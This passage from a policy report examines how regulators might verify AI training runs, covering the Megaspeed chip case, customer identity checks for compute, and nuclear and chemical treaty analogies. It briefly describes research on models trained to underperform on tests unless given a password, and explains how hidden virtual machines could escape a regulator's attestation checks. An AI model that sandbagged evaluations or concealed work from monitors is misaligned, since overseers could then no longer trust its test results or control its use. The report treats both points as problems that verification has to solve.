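Attestation could have helped with the first row and hardly at all with the rest. The host role takes up two rows because Speedmatrix put its own servers in rented halls, according to Tan (2026), *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. One of the landlords, Bridge, owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, has since removed Megaspeed as a tenant, according to Tom's Hardware. The server owner and the landlord may therefore both have physical access to a server, and the security of its keys depends on who has that access.

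The records list refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion and $1.52 billion in March 2025, for systems built on Blackwell chips. A further agreement would add 44,820 petaflops, or about 4.5×10¹⁹ operations a second. If that figure counts operations in the same way as the invented cluster's, it is roughly four and a half times as large, enough to reach the EU threshold in under three days. Another Apex agreement covers 2,248 computing modules, and Speedmatrix ordered exactly 2,248 servers with H200 chips from Aivres, so they may well be the same machines. Reuters could not establish which transactions went ahead, who ultimately used all the equipment, or whether anyone obtained the export licences that some of it may have needed.

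These records have two possible explanations. If the servers stayed in Malaysia and Alibaba's engineers used them remotely, the arrangement could have been legal renting. If the servers went on to China without a licence, it was smuggling. A location check would help to distinguish these cases, but the customer's name would still come from the contracts. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will use every legal avenue to defend its reputation. NVIDIA's response is quoted in the headline of Stanciuc (2026), *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*.

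#### Inspections and a census

American and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed in person in June 2025. That December, the company said inspections by the US, Malaysia and NVIDIA had found no evidence of violations, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Malaysia's trade ministry later denied having cleared Megaspeed and described its own visits as routine monitoring.

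CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and check its compliance. An honest census would be good evidence against diversion but would reveal little about Megaspeed's customers.

#### A serial number in a loan filing

In November, Bloomberg reported that filings with Chinese regulators showed restricted Blackwell hardware at a Shanghai data centre with ties to Megaspeed and its former head, Alice Huang. A firm called Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged one rack, a GB300 NVL72 with 72 GPUs, as security for a bank loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million). *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Found in a Shanghai Data Center* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the filing gave the rack's serial number, which Bloomberg looked up in a public warranty database. *Nvidia Blackwell chips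 pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that the search identified the manufacturer as Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker. Shuoyao describes its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation".

An attestation report from that rack would have passed every check, and a landmark in Shanghai could have placed the rack in the region if the owner had let it reply. The bank filing showed who claimed to own it. Banks want serial numbers so they can seize the right equipment if the borrower defaults. Shuoyao therefore had a strong reason to give the correct one. The same goes for a registered pledge that connects Speedmatrix to Apex. A regulator should give more weight to a record that two parties with opposed interests made for their own purposes than to a declaration written for the regulator. The serial number still led only to the manufacturer, and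 the public record does not show how the rack got to Shanghai or whose work it ran.

#### Who owns the owner

*Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) describes corporate records of the pledge. In June 2024 Speedmatrix gave Apex rights over certain computing equipment in case Speedmatrix failed to meet its obligations, and the pledge was still active in November 2026. Culper Research, a short-seller, had alleged in May that Alibaba may have passed billions of dollars through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's chips. Culper profits if NVIDIA's shares fall, so it has a motive to make the connection look bad.

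Megaspeed's ownership is harder to trace. Its only shareholder is a Singapore company called Swiftdata, and the two companies have the same sole director. A reporter who visited Swiftdata's registered address found an interior design firm, whose co-founder had worked there for more than four years and had never heard of either company (Liang 2026, *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*). Swiftdata and the design firm share a company secretary, so the address may have an ordinary administrative explanation.

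The Singapore register lists Alice Huang as a Megaspeed director only from March to November 2023. According to the US departments, she was chief executive when officers interviewed her in June 2025, nineteen months after she left the board. A chief executive need not be a director, so the filings may be correct, but they don't record who makes the decisions. Singapore's prime minister says the authorities there investigated her and found no basis for prosecution.

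### Three routes in trade and procurement records

C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks through public records, searched Chinese government documents, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers for evidence of restricted NVIDIA chips. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) sorts the results into three routes by which the chips probably reach Chinese users.

Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Sellers without the relevant credentials supplied them as part of much larger contracts. Procurement notices identified the buyers, though the chips' location would also have been strong evidence, since a restricted chip on a Chinese campus is suspicious in itself.

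According to trade data, 50 shipments of chips worth about $13.4 million went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China from 2023 to 2025. Timing the chips' replies could have caught them if they were online. The names of the senders and receivers came from the shipping records, though a receiver in Hong Kong may only be another trader.

The last route is opaque ownership, as with Megaspeed, which had $4.6 billion of imports. Kondi says, tentatively, that its ultimate owners form a web that "may have ties" to China. A location check would not have helped identify those owners.

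Kondi says these counts almost certainly understate the traffic, and larger cases support that. Prosecutors have charged a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each server held eight accelerators, the case involves more than 7,300 chips, compared with 56 in the university contracts.

### Making providers know their customers

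Banks must verify their customers' identities before moving money for them, a duty usually called know-your-customer, or KYC. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed the same duty for companies that rent out large amounts of computing. The provider would check each customer's identity, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government, without needing to see the customer's code or data. Ansari describes how the monitoring would work: the provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reached set fractions of a regulatory threshold.

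Renting chips has one advantage over selling them. A provider that learns a tenant lied can cut off access the same day, whereas a government that learns a buyer lied has to find the chips.

#### What became of the American rules

The US executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring cloud providers to check the identity of foreign customers, though Ansari writes that the order itself imposed the checks. The rules Commerce proposed in January 2024 would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and their owners, and to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The order's provisional threshold for a large model was 10²⁶ operations, so providers would not have had to report model M, which took less than a tenth of that.

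Commerce had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The proposal also rested on a 2021 order about foreign hackers who rent American servers, so Commerce could in principle have finished the identity checks. But remote access was still legal in August 2026, and Stanciuc reports doubt over whether the export-control bureau has any power over cloud deals, since its authority developed around physical goods. The House has passed a bill to give it that power, and the December defence bill also covers remote access. The same doubt applies to the blacklisting of Apex, which restricts the American goods Apex can receive but does not clearly stop it from renting computing.

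The rules in force are narrower. American providers may not serve people or companies under US sanctions, so they screen customers' names against sanctions lists. Guidance that Commerce published in May 2025 warns chip exporters that they may need a licence if they know that a foreign cloud company will use the chips to train models for a Chinese firm, where the training would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Because this depends on what the exporter knows, it is weaker than a duty to find out. In Europe, the AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the model's provider and does not require the data centre that rented out the machines to identify its tenants.

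#### Where an identity check would have stopped

If Speedmatrix had followed such a scheme, it could easily have identified Apex, which is registered in Singapore and whose parent is Alibaba. But if Apex resold the computing, Speedmatrix would also have needed Apex to check its own customers. A KYC rule for computing therefore has to cover resellers, which is why the 2024 proposal did.

The usual way to find out who is behind a company is to identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Banks commonly ask for the name of everyone with a stake of 25% or more. Five equal partners would all fall below that threshold, so bank rules usually also require the name of at least one person who runs the company.

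Even a perfect ownership check can miss influence that comes through contracts. On paper, Swiftdata holds every Megaspeed share and Apex holds none. But the two deposits in the records add up to $3.64 billion, more than Megaspeed's total assets at the end of 2024, and Apex has a claim on the equipment of Megaspeed's subsidiary. Some of the recorded amounts overlap or may never have been paid. Even so, a customer in that position could have considerable influence over a company without owning any of it.

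#### Splitting the work

A customer can also divide a job among several providers. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ operations and each provider raises a warning at half of it. A run of 1.2×10²⁵ split evenly among three providers would put 4×10²⁴ at each, and nobody would raise a warning. For this reason, Ansari identifies coordination between providers as the main difficulty with KYC. A central body could add up the totals, but only if it can tell that the three accounts belong to one customer, who could hide this by opening each account through a different shell company.

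The signed training records can help because the hash of the starting weights links a continued run to the earlier one, even if the accounts are under different names. A body that received the records from every provider could link the runs without identifying anybody, then demand the identity of whoever crossed the threshold. This requires all providers to take part, including those in countries that profit from not asking who the customers are.

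### What an organisation's signature adds

The regulator could ask the declared customer and controller to sign the declaration with their own keys. AMD's processors already support customer signatures. The customer can sign the launch settings of a virtual machine, and the attestation report then includes a hash of the customer's public key.

As with a chip's key, a valid signature shows only that somebody used the key. The certificate's issuer links the key to a legal person, and that link is only as reliable as the issuer's check. If the Irish company generates a key and labels it "Irish company", the regulator learns nothing new. European law has a stronger version called a qualified electronic seal, for which a supervised issuer first verifies the organisation. Courts must then presume that sealed data came from that organisation unaltered.

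A verifier can be misled even when the issuer does its job correctly. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company in Kentucky named Stripe, Inc, the same name as a large payments firm, and bought a type of web certificate that made browsers display a verified company name. This cost less than $200 and involved no break-in. A visitor would have seen a valid certificate for a company that really had that name. Certificates for training declarations should include a registration number and a country, so that verifiers don't have to rely on the name alone.

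Signatures are more useful for establishing liability than for detecting false declarations. A company that has sealed a false declaration can't easily blame a clerk, and its directors may hesitate before approving one. But the Irish company in the invented case would willingly sign as controller, and its signature would be genuine.

Attestation can also give a regulator evidence of which key-holder could open the finished model first. The measured training program could encrypt the weights so that only one declared key can open them, and the hardware could sign a record of this. The key-holder could immediately pass the model to someone else, so this evidence is useful only if the regulator can trust the key-holder, and not if it is a shell company.

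### Holding a state answerable instead

Nuclear inspectors mostly avoid the question of who ordered an activity. Under Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without nuclear weapons accepts safeguards on the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities within its territory, under its jurisdiction, or "carried out under its control anywhere". Even if a private utility runs the reactor and a foreign firm owns the fuel, the state must account for the material, and the IAEA holds the state responsible if some goes missing.

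An AI agreement could require each state to declare every large training run on its territory. If Norway failed to declare one, it would be in breach whether the customer was Irish, Brazilian or a shell company. Large data centres suit such a rule because they are hard to move and use a lot of electricity. If the rule applies equally to everyone, such as a duty to report any run above a threshold, inspectors don't need to know who controlled the run.

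The customer's identity does matter when a rule depends on who gets the model, as with export controls or a treaty that gives each state a yearly allowance of training compute. Under such a treaty, the Brazilian laboratory training in Norway would use up Norway's allowance and take the model home. When nuclear material moves between countries, safeguards agreements settle when responsibility passes from the sending state to the receiving one, and the IAEA compares the two states' reports of the shipment. Training runs could be reported in a similar way, with the host state reporting each run and its customer, and the customer's state reporting the runs its companies ordered abroad. An Irish shell company could still hide the Brazilian laboratory, but Ireland would be responsible for reporting the shell company's runs and would have a reason to ask who was behind it.

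Nuclear safeguards have also missed outsourced work. In the early 2000s the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had parts for Libyan uranium centrifuges made in a Malaysian factory, which said it thought they were for the oil and gas industry. Safeguards on nuclear material did not catch this, because there was no nuclear material in Malaysia. In 2004 the UN Security Council responded with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have laws that stop private parties from helping nuclear weapons programmes. A host that rents out computing is more like the factory than a reactor, since it sells an ordinary service and may not know what the customer is using it for.

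Each government in the Megaspeed affair is currently enforcing its own law. Singapore is investigating possible breaches of Singapore law, Malaysia is looking for illegal re-exports, and the United States is investigating breaches of American export rules. Singapore's prime minister, referring to chips that pass through the country, said that he did not want it "used and abused as a conduit", according to Bot Mutiny. No treaty makes Singapore, Malaysia or China answerable for a model that a Chinese company trains on servers that never leave Malaysia.

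## Judging what the training was for

The company says it trained model M for medical research. No field in an attestation report bears on this claim, and better hardware would not add one. During the nine-day run, a machine could record which chips were used, which program ran and which weights file it produced. But a purpose exists in people's minds, and people on the same project can have different ones. The researchers may want a model that reads scans, while the director who approved the budget hopes for a defence contract. Their purposes can also change after training ends, without any change to the weights.

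In 2022 the drug-discovery company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals described an experiment with software that normally steered its search for new medicines away from toxic molecules. For a conference on weapons control, its scientists had the software look for toxic molecules instead. In under six hours it proposed 40,000, including known nerve agents. Both before and after the experiment, the company could have truthfully declared that it had built the software for medical research.

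A regulator who asks about purpose might want to know what the company intended during the run, what the model is good for, or what its owners will do with it next year. Technical evidence mostly concerns what the model is good for.

### Laws that depend on purpose

The regulator still has to judge what the training was for, because some laws depend on it. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems that public or private organisations sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The EU's *Recital 24*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, justifies this exemption partly by the EU treaties and partly by the international law that already governs defence. A system sold for both military and civilian purposes stays under the Act. The EU's *Article 2 Scope* (2024) also excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research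 and development.

These exclusions reverse the usual incentive to lie. A state bound by a treaty restricting military AI would want to pass off a military run as civilian, whereas a company under the AI Act gains by claiming a military or scientific purpose, because it then escapes all the Act's duties. If the company could persuade the regulator that model M existed only for scientific research, it could train M with more than 10²⁵ operations without taking on extra duties.

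The words "exclusively" and "sole" help the regulator because they make a claim easier to disprove. One paying civilian customer is enough to refute a claim that a system is exclusively military, although no amount of evidence could confirm it. The company declared that the purpose was medical research but did not rule out others, so a defence contract would not contradict its declaration. To get a claim that evidence could disprove, the regulator should ask the company to declare that the model has no other purpose.

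Even a lawyer with all the facts may struggle to classify some uses. A legal analysis on Verfassungsblog argues that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. An intelligence service and a police force might use the same program to look for the same terrorist cell, but the Act would apply only to the police.

Other rules depend on purpose, including US guidance to chip exporters about foreign cloud companies. Ansari notes that customer checks for computing would record each customer's stated purpose, but this only means that the cloud provider would hold the declaration instead of the regulator.

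### What technical evidence can rule out

#### The type of work

A regulator can ask whether the machines were training AI at all. Software can use measurements such as power use, network traffic and how busy the accelerators are to estimate what kind of job is running. Ansari calls this workload classification. Classifiers trained on records from an MIT computing cluster identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model.

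That figure comes from settings where nobody was trying to disguise a job. Nobody has systematically tested how accurate the classifiers are when a customer disguises the work as something else. Accuracy falls when a customer spreads training across several providers.

Even with honest customers, a classifier that is 95% accurate can produce many false warnings. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 large jobs a year, 500 of which are AI training, and the classifier is wrong 5% of the time for both kinds of job. It would catch 475 of the training runs and miss 25. It would also flag 475 of the other 9,500 jobs, so half of its warnings would be false.

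Power use alone is a cruder signal. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. If each of the company's 10,000 accelerators drew 700 watts, together they would use 168,000 kilowatt-hours a day, which is hard to hide from an electricity supplier. But climate and financial models also draw a lot of power for long periods, as do simulations of molecules, which a medical company might say it was running. No published study measures how often people relying on power readings mistake such work for training.

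Good workload classification could disprove a company's false claim that it was forecasting the weather, but it cannot distinguish a medical training run from a military one, because the accelerators do the same arithmetic in both.

#### The data

Property attestation can tie a model to the hash of its training data. If the regulator can also examine the data, either at a neutral site or through an approved program that reports only a summary, it can rule out purposes that need data the model wasn't trained on, such as translating intercepted messages when the model was trained only on chest scans.

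This works well for narrow models and badly for broad ones. Model M's 13.3 trillion training tokens far exceed all the medical text that exists. PubMed Central, the American archive of free biomedical papers, holds roughly ten million articles, which at 8,000 tokens each come to 80 billion tokens, or 0.6% of the total. The regulator could fairly ask what the rest was for. The company would reasonably answer that a model has to learn language and general reasoning before it can learn medicine. Developers normally build medical language models this way, but a defence contractor could give the same answer.

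#### Safety tests

Signed records can also cover a model's test scores. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule requiring developers to test how much frontier models would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. If model M scored very low on such a test, that would be evidence against the company having built it to design weapons.

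A poor test result would not count for much if the company had prepared the model to do badly. In 2024 Greenblatt and colleagues trained language models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and badly otherwise. Further training usually brought the hidden ability back, so a tester with access to the weights has a better chance of finding it than one who can only ask the model questions. A model that is weak when tested can also become strong later through fine-tuning.

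A high score proves even less about purpose, since a hospital's toxicology department and a weapons laboratory both want a model that understands poisons. Baker and colleagues note more generally that a verifier can confirm a model scored below some limit, but someone has to judge separately whether that limit addresses the danger.

#### The amount of computing

The number of operations can rule out a purpose by being too low or too high for it. A run of 10²⁰ operations did not produce a general-purpose model that competes with the best, and 8×10²⁴ would be hard to justify for a program that sorts skin photographs. ESM3, a large protein model released in 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations, an eighth of the total for model M. The company's figure is therefore high for biology but not absurd, particularly two years later.

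| Evidence | Purposes it can rule out | Purposes it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Workload classification | Work other than AI training, if nobody disguised it | Every use of a trained model |
| Data the model read | Uses that need data it never saw | Anything that general text supports |
| Signed test results | Uses that need an ability the model lacks | Uses that later training makes possible |
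| Amount of computing | Frontier models, if the run was small; narrow tools, if it was huge | Everything that normally takes a similar amount |

### "Purposes unknown"

Nuclear inspectors faced the same difficulty, since a country can use plutonium in a reactor or in a bomb. Most of their agreements are based on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972). Paragraph 28 gives the aim as timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material to nuclear weapons "or for purposes unknown".

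Those last words spare inspectors from having to find out what happened to missing material. An overview of safeguards that the IAEA published in 1980 calls them very important for this reason. The inspectors need to establish only that material is missing, which they can do by measuring and subtracting:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships out 350 kg. Its records show that 150 kg should be left, but inspectors measure 141 kg, so 9 kg is unaccounted for. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a significant quantity, roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. The figure for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg.

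The inspectors still have to allow for measurement error. The missing 9 kg needs an explanation if they can measure the stock to within 1 kg, but it may be only measurement error if they could be off by 10 kg. The IAEA therefore set itself a target probability of detection, usually 90% to 95%. It also set a detection time based on how quickly a state could turn the material into weapon parts, from about a week for plutonium metal to about a year for low-enriched uranium.

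Missing nuclear material prompts an inquiry but doesn't by itself prove diversion. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, explains that the negotiators of INFCIRC/153 wanted a realistic standard of proof, because inspectors were unlikely to find a bomb. Under paragraph 19, the IAEA's Board may report a state to the UN Security Council if the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". But Carlson argues that the Board can't treat every unknown purpose as diversion. The evidence has to make diversion more likely than not, and the agency must seriously investigate any reasonable explanation the state gives. By 2022 the Board had found six states in non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria.

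The agreements also don't forbid all military uses. A state may withdraw nuclear material from normal safeguards to fuel a submarine if it tells the IAEA and agrees on arrangements for the material's return. The agreements ban using the material for nuclear weapons, a purpose much easier to define than "military use".

### Chemicals that fit their purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and includes purpose in its definition of a weapon. Under Article II, a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and the "types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The Convention lists the permitted purposes, which include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement, and treats all others as prohibited.

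According to the NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from the Indian authority that implements the Convention, the condition on types and quantities guards against abuse of the condition on intent. Anyone can claim that a chemical is for research, but an inspector can measure how much of it there is. A few grams of sarin in a university laboratory might be for testing gas masks, but 50 tonnes could not be. The Convention limits each country to a total of one tonne of the chemicals on its strictest list, which includes sarin.

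The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the riskiest chemicals into three lists according to how toxic they are, whether armies have used them and how much industry needs them. States must declare facilities that handle more than set amounts, and inspectors then visit. If a visit leaves doubts that discussions with the state can't clear up, the matter goes to the Convention's Executive Council.

The test is weakest for chemicals that industry uses in bulk. *What Is A Chemical Weapon?*, a fact sheet revised in 2000 by the OPCW, which enforces the Convention, gives chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide as examples. Armies used all three in the First World War, and factories now need them for ordinary products. Syria joined the Convention in 2013, and international investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped chlorine on towns in 2014 and 2015. Until the attacks showed its purpose,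 an inspection of Syria's chlorine would probably have found nothing wrong, because countries also need chlorine to treat water.

### The inquiry into Iran

The IAEA's longest public investigation into the purpose of nuclear work concerned Iran. From 2002 the agency grew worried that organisations linked to the Iranian military were working on a nuclear warhead, which Iran denied. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) gives its conclusions on 12 areas of concern.

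The agency could not answer the question with the missing-material test. In 2011 inspectors found a possible discrepancy of several kilograms of natural uranium in the records of old experiments, but in 2014 the agency concluded that it was within measurement error. So the agency had to use other evidence: documents, intelligence from member states, purchasing records, satellite pictures, samples, visits to workshops, and meetings where its specialists questioned Iranian specialists. It looked at how well this evidence fitted together over time.

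Much of the work was checking Iran's explanations. Iran said it had developed a type of fast-acting detonator to prevent accidents with explosives, and in 2014 it gave the agency a list of five such accidents. The agency found they didn't match the dates of the programme and had nothing to do with it. The following year Iran supplied six more. The dates of these matched, but at least one accident did not seem to involve a detonator.

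The agency could draw firm conclusions only when an activity had few innocent explanations:

| Activity | Other possible reasons for it | The IAEA's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-acting detonators | Growing use in industry and conventional weapons | Relevant to a nuclear device |
| A technique for setting off explosives at many points | A small number of other uses | Relevant to a nuclear device |
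| Computer modelling | Conventional weapons for some of it, none for the rest | Iran had modelled a nuclear device |
| A building at the Parchin military site | Chemical storage, according to Iran | Evidence does not support Iran's account |

The Parchin building was the clearest case of a stated purpose that failed a test. Iran said it had always stored chemicals for making explosives there. Samples taken in September 2015 contained no traces of explosives or their ingredients, which long-term storage would have left. Satellite pictures also supported earlier signs that a large cylinder had stood at the site in 2000. Member states had told the agency that the cylinder was a chamber for explosive tests.

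But the agency had first asked to visit in February 2012. Over the next three and a half years, satellites saw workers cover the building, replace parts of its walls and roof, demolish five other structures and scrape the ground around it. When inspectors got in, the cylinder was not there. The agency said these changes had seriously undermined its ability to verify.

The agency concluded overall that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear weapon until the end of 2003, and that the effort had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring some of the skills. It found no credible sign of such work after 2009. This is a good result for an inquiry into purpose, but it came 12 years after the main programme stopped, and the agency had help from several countries' intelligence services while the Security Council demanded Iran's cooperation.

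### Whether AI leaves similar inconsistencies

A verifier of AI training could copy these methods by making the company declare its purpose along with the data it needed, the tests it planned to run, the amount of computing, who was paying and who would get the model. Any of these might not fit the stated purpose. A company that says it is doing medical research but has hired missile engineers, bought aerial photographs and been funded by a defence ministry would face the sort of questions Iran faced about its detonators.

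Verifying AI training has one advantage over nuclear inspection. Iran had years to alter the Parchin site, but a company can't alter records of its data, settings and tests undetected once the hardware has signed them and the regulator holds the hashes. Even if the regulator first had doubts three years later, it could still check the evidence from the run, provided that the company had kept the files behind the hashes and nobody had stolen the signing keys.

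The developer's own tests may be the most revealing of these records, because engineers have to measure whether a model is improving at its intended task. A company training a model to guide drones would need to test how well it guides drones, and would struggle to explain those tests if it claimed the model was for monitoring crops. A dishonest company could run the tests on a machine outside the audit, but it would then have to keep the results, and the people who used them, away from the inspectors.

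People are the other source of evidence. Three of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues propose are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence agencies. Interviews could expose contradictions between employees' accounts of what the model was for. These methods need little new technology, so states could start using them sooner than most of the hardware. Baker and colleagues admit that nobody knows how well these methods would work, since that depends on how many people know the truth and how loyal they are or how well they lie. Other governments may also find it hard to check an intelligence agency's claims. Aarne and Petrie, whose guarantee processors are among the most ambitious hardware proposals, say that broader policy goals will also need conventional, less technical checks.

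These methods work best for a model built to do one thing, but the models regulators worry about most are general-purpose. Developers train them on text about every subject, test them on tasks from law exams to programming, and use as much computing as they can afford, whoever the customers will be. A civilian laboratory and a military one would make nearly the same choices, so there may be no mismatch to find.

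A training record may reveal little about how a model will be used. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted a publicly downloadable Llama model with 13 billion parameters for military intelligence work, although Meta's licence prohibited military use. Within days, Meta announced that it would let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama. An inspector with a complete signed record of how Meta trained the model would have found no sign of either use.

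The adaptation would also have been easy to miss. The Chinese researchers used about 100,000 records of military conversations. If each record had 1,000 tokens and training passed over them once, the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives about 8×10¹⁸ operations. One of the invented company's 10,000 accelerators could do that in a little over two hours. Every proposed threshold is far higher, and a classifier designed to detect large training runs would not flag it.

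Inspectors could instead look at how people use the model, since a general-purpose model's purposes come mostly from its use. A company that offers model M only as an online service has customer accounts and logs, and signed chat records could show that the logs are genuine. But reading the logs would expose the private chats of patients and paying customers, and an army that ran its own copy would not keep logs for foreign inspectors. Once the company publishes the weights, people can run the model on their own computers, so no single place has records of all its use.

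A treaty could avoid part of the problem by banning specific activities that have few innocent explanations, much as the nuclear agreements ban bombs but permit submarine reactors. For example, it could ban training a model on secret weapon designs, because a hospital has no reason to do this and the training data would reveal it. Such a ban would not cover most military uses of general-purpose models. To limit those too, a treaty would have to restrict the models themselves, for example by their total training compute, and apply the same limit to hospitals and armies.

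## Checking that nothing was left out

A limit on total training compute works only if the regulator knows about all of the training. More attestation reports don't help verify the company's last claim, that it left nothing out, because the regulator can challenge only the chips it knows about.

Gloria Z points out that a gap remains even when the chips are known. The hypervisor, the host's program for creating virtual machines, can start another confidential virtual machine beside the one the regulator checked. The hardware isolates the two from each other, so the report on the checked machine contains nothing about the other. This isolation normally protects a cloud customer from the host, but here it would let the host hide work from the regulator.

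### A hidden 1%

Gloria Z wrote during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers have drafted a treaty against the premature creation of superintelligence. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 accelerators that each do 10¹⁵ operations a second. Its attestation reports make every chip look busy with permitted work, but 1% of the computing goes elsewhere:

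0.01 × 10,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ operations a second

10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

How much this matters depends on the legal limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or governing AI internationally, four of which would make training illegal above a set number of operations. The limit is 10²⁴ in the MIRI draft, 10²⁵ in another proposal and 10²⁷ in the other two. At 10¹⁷ operations a second, the hidden work would reach 10²⁵ in a little over three years and 10²⁷ in about three centuries.

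The invented company's cluster is the same size as the one in the example. Model M, at 8×10²⁴ operations, would be eight times MIRI's limit, so a true declaration would already reveal a breach of that treaty and could not cover for hidden training. Under the EU AI Act, the company would still be 2×10²⁴ operations below the threshold, and a hidden 1% of the cluster would take 231 days to perform that many. During the nine-day run, 1% comes to only 8×10²² operations.

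The larger gap is the other 356 days of the year, since the company's reports cover nine. In that time, the same machines could do about 3×10²⁶ operations, enough for 38 more runs the size of model M.

### What nuclear inspectors used besides the declaration

Until 1991, the IAEA mostly checked that the nuclear material a state had declared was still there. Iraq had declared its research reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and inspectors who visited in November 1990 found it in place. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the agency much wider access to Iraq, and it uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings outside the inspectors' normal route. Similarly, an AI developer could declare one virtual machine and run undeclared training in a second one on the same server.

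The inspectors used intelligence from other governments, information from a defector, samples, and documents seized on site to find the programme. In September 1991 Iraqi forces held one team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it refused to hand back the documents it had taken.

In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that states can add to their existing ones. A state that adopts it must also declare places that contain no nuclear material, such as factories for centrifuge parts and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places at short notice and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium. The protocol is voluntary. In its yearly findings, the IAEA can conclude that all nuclear material stayed in peaceful use for states that have the protocol in force, but for other states it vouches only for the declared material.

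South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and taken them apart before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and the IAEA had to judge whether the country had declared all the enriched uranium it had ever made. Inspectors went through years of operating records from the enrichment plant. The uranium going in and coming out did not balance at first, so the agency looked again at the plant's waste, which holds whatever uranium the process failed to extract. In 1993 it concluded that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced. The government had also let inspectors visit any place they had a reason to see, including military sites.

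New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, was easier to check because it limited things that are hard to hide. Each missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifier, and the two sides exchanged a full database every six months. They also exchanged more than 25,000 notifications of changes over the life of the treaty. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the host stated how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors picked a missile to check. Silos and submarines are visible to satellites, which both sides had promised not to obstruct, so an undeclared one would probably have been seen. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage, which neither side could have counted.

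In-person inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Once Russia stopped supplying data, the United States had to rely on its own intelligence. An AI agreement that depended entirely on registries and inspections would be just as vulnerable to a dispute between its members.

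One of nuclear inspectors' best tools is testing for particles of enriched uranium, which can stay in a room for years. AI inspectors would have no equivalent, because an accelerator keeps no trace of a training run once somebody clears its memory. A check like South Africa's would be possible only if somebody had kept good records during training.

### Chips that nobody declared

Baker and colleagues divide undeclared computing into hidden uses of known data centres and hidden data centres. To deal with hidden data centres, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for suspicious buildings, because tens of thousands of data centres exist but fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. A registry would list each chip's owner and location, and inspectors would check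 a random sample and leave cameras behind. Scher and Thiergart think states could start this now if they had the political will, but expected secure location checks built into the chips to take at least two years.

A registry gives the regulator a list that the audited company didn't write. If NVIDIA's records show that it sold the company 13,000 accelerators and the company declared 10,000, the company has to account for the other 3,000. If the records also show 10,000, the company could still have bought more through a trader.

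The difficulty is accounting for chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million were in China, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million untraced. That is an upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, not an estimate of it, but a million accelerators like the invented company's could repeat all of model M's training in a little over two hours.

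Knowing who owns a chip doesn't tell an inspector which building it is in. Epoch AI had located the facilities for only 15% of the chips, though it was looking only for large sites. How easily an outsider can find a site depends on its size:

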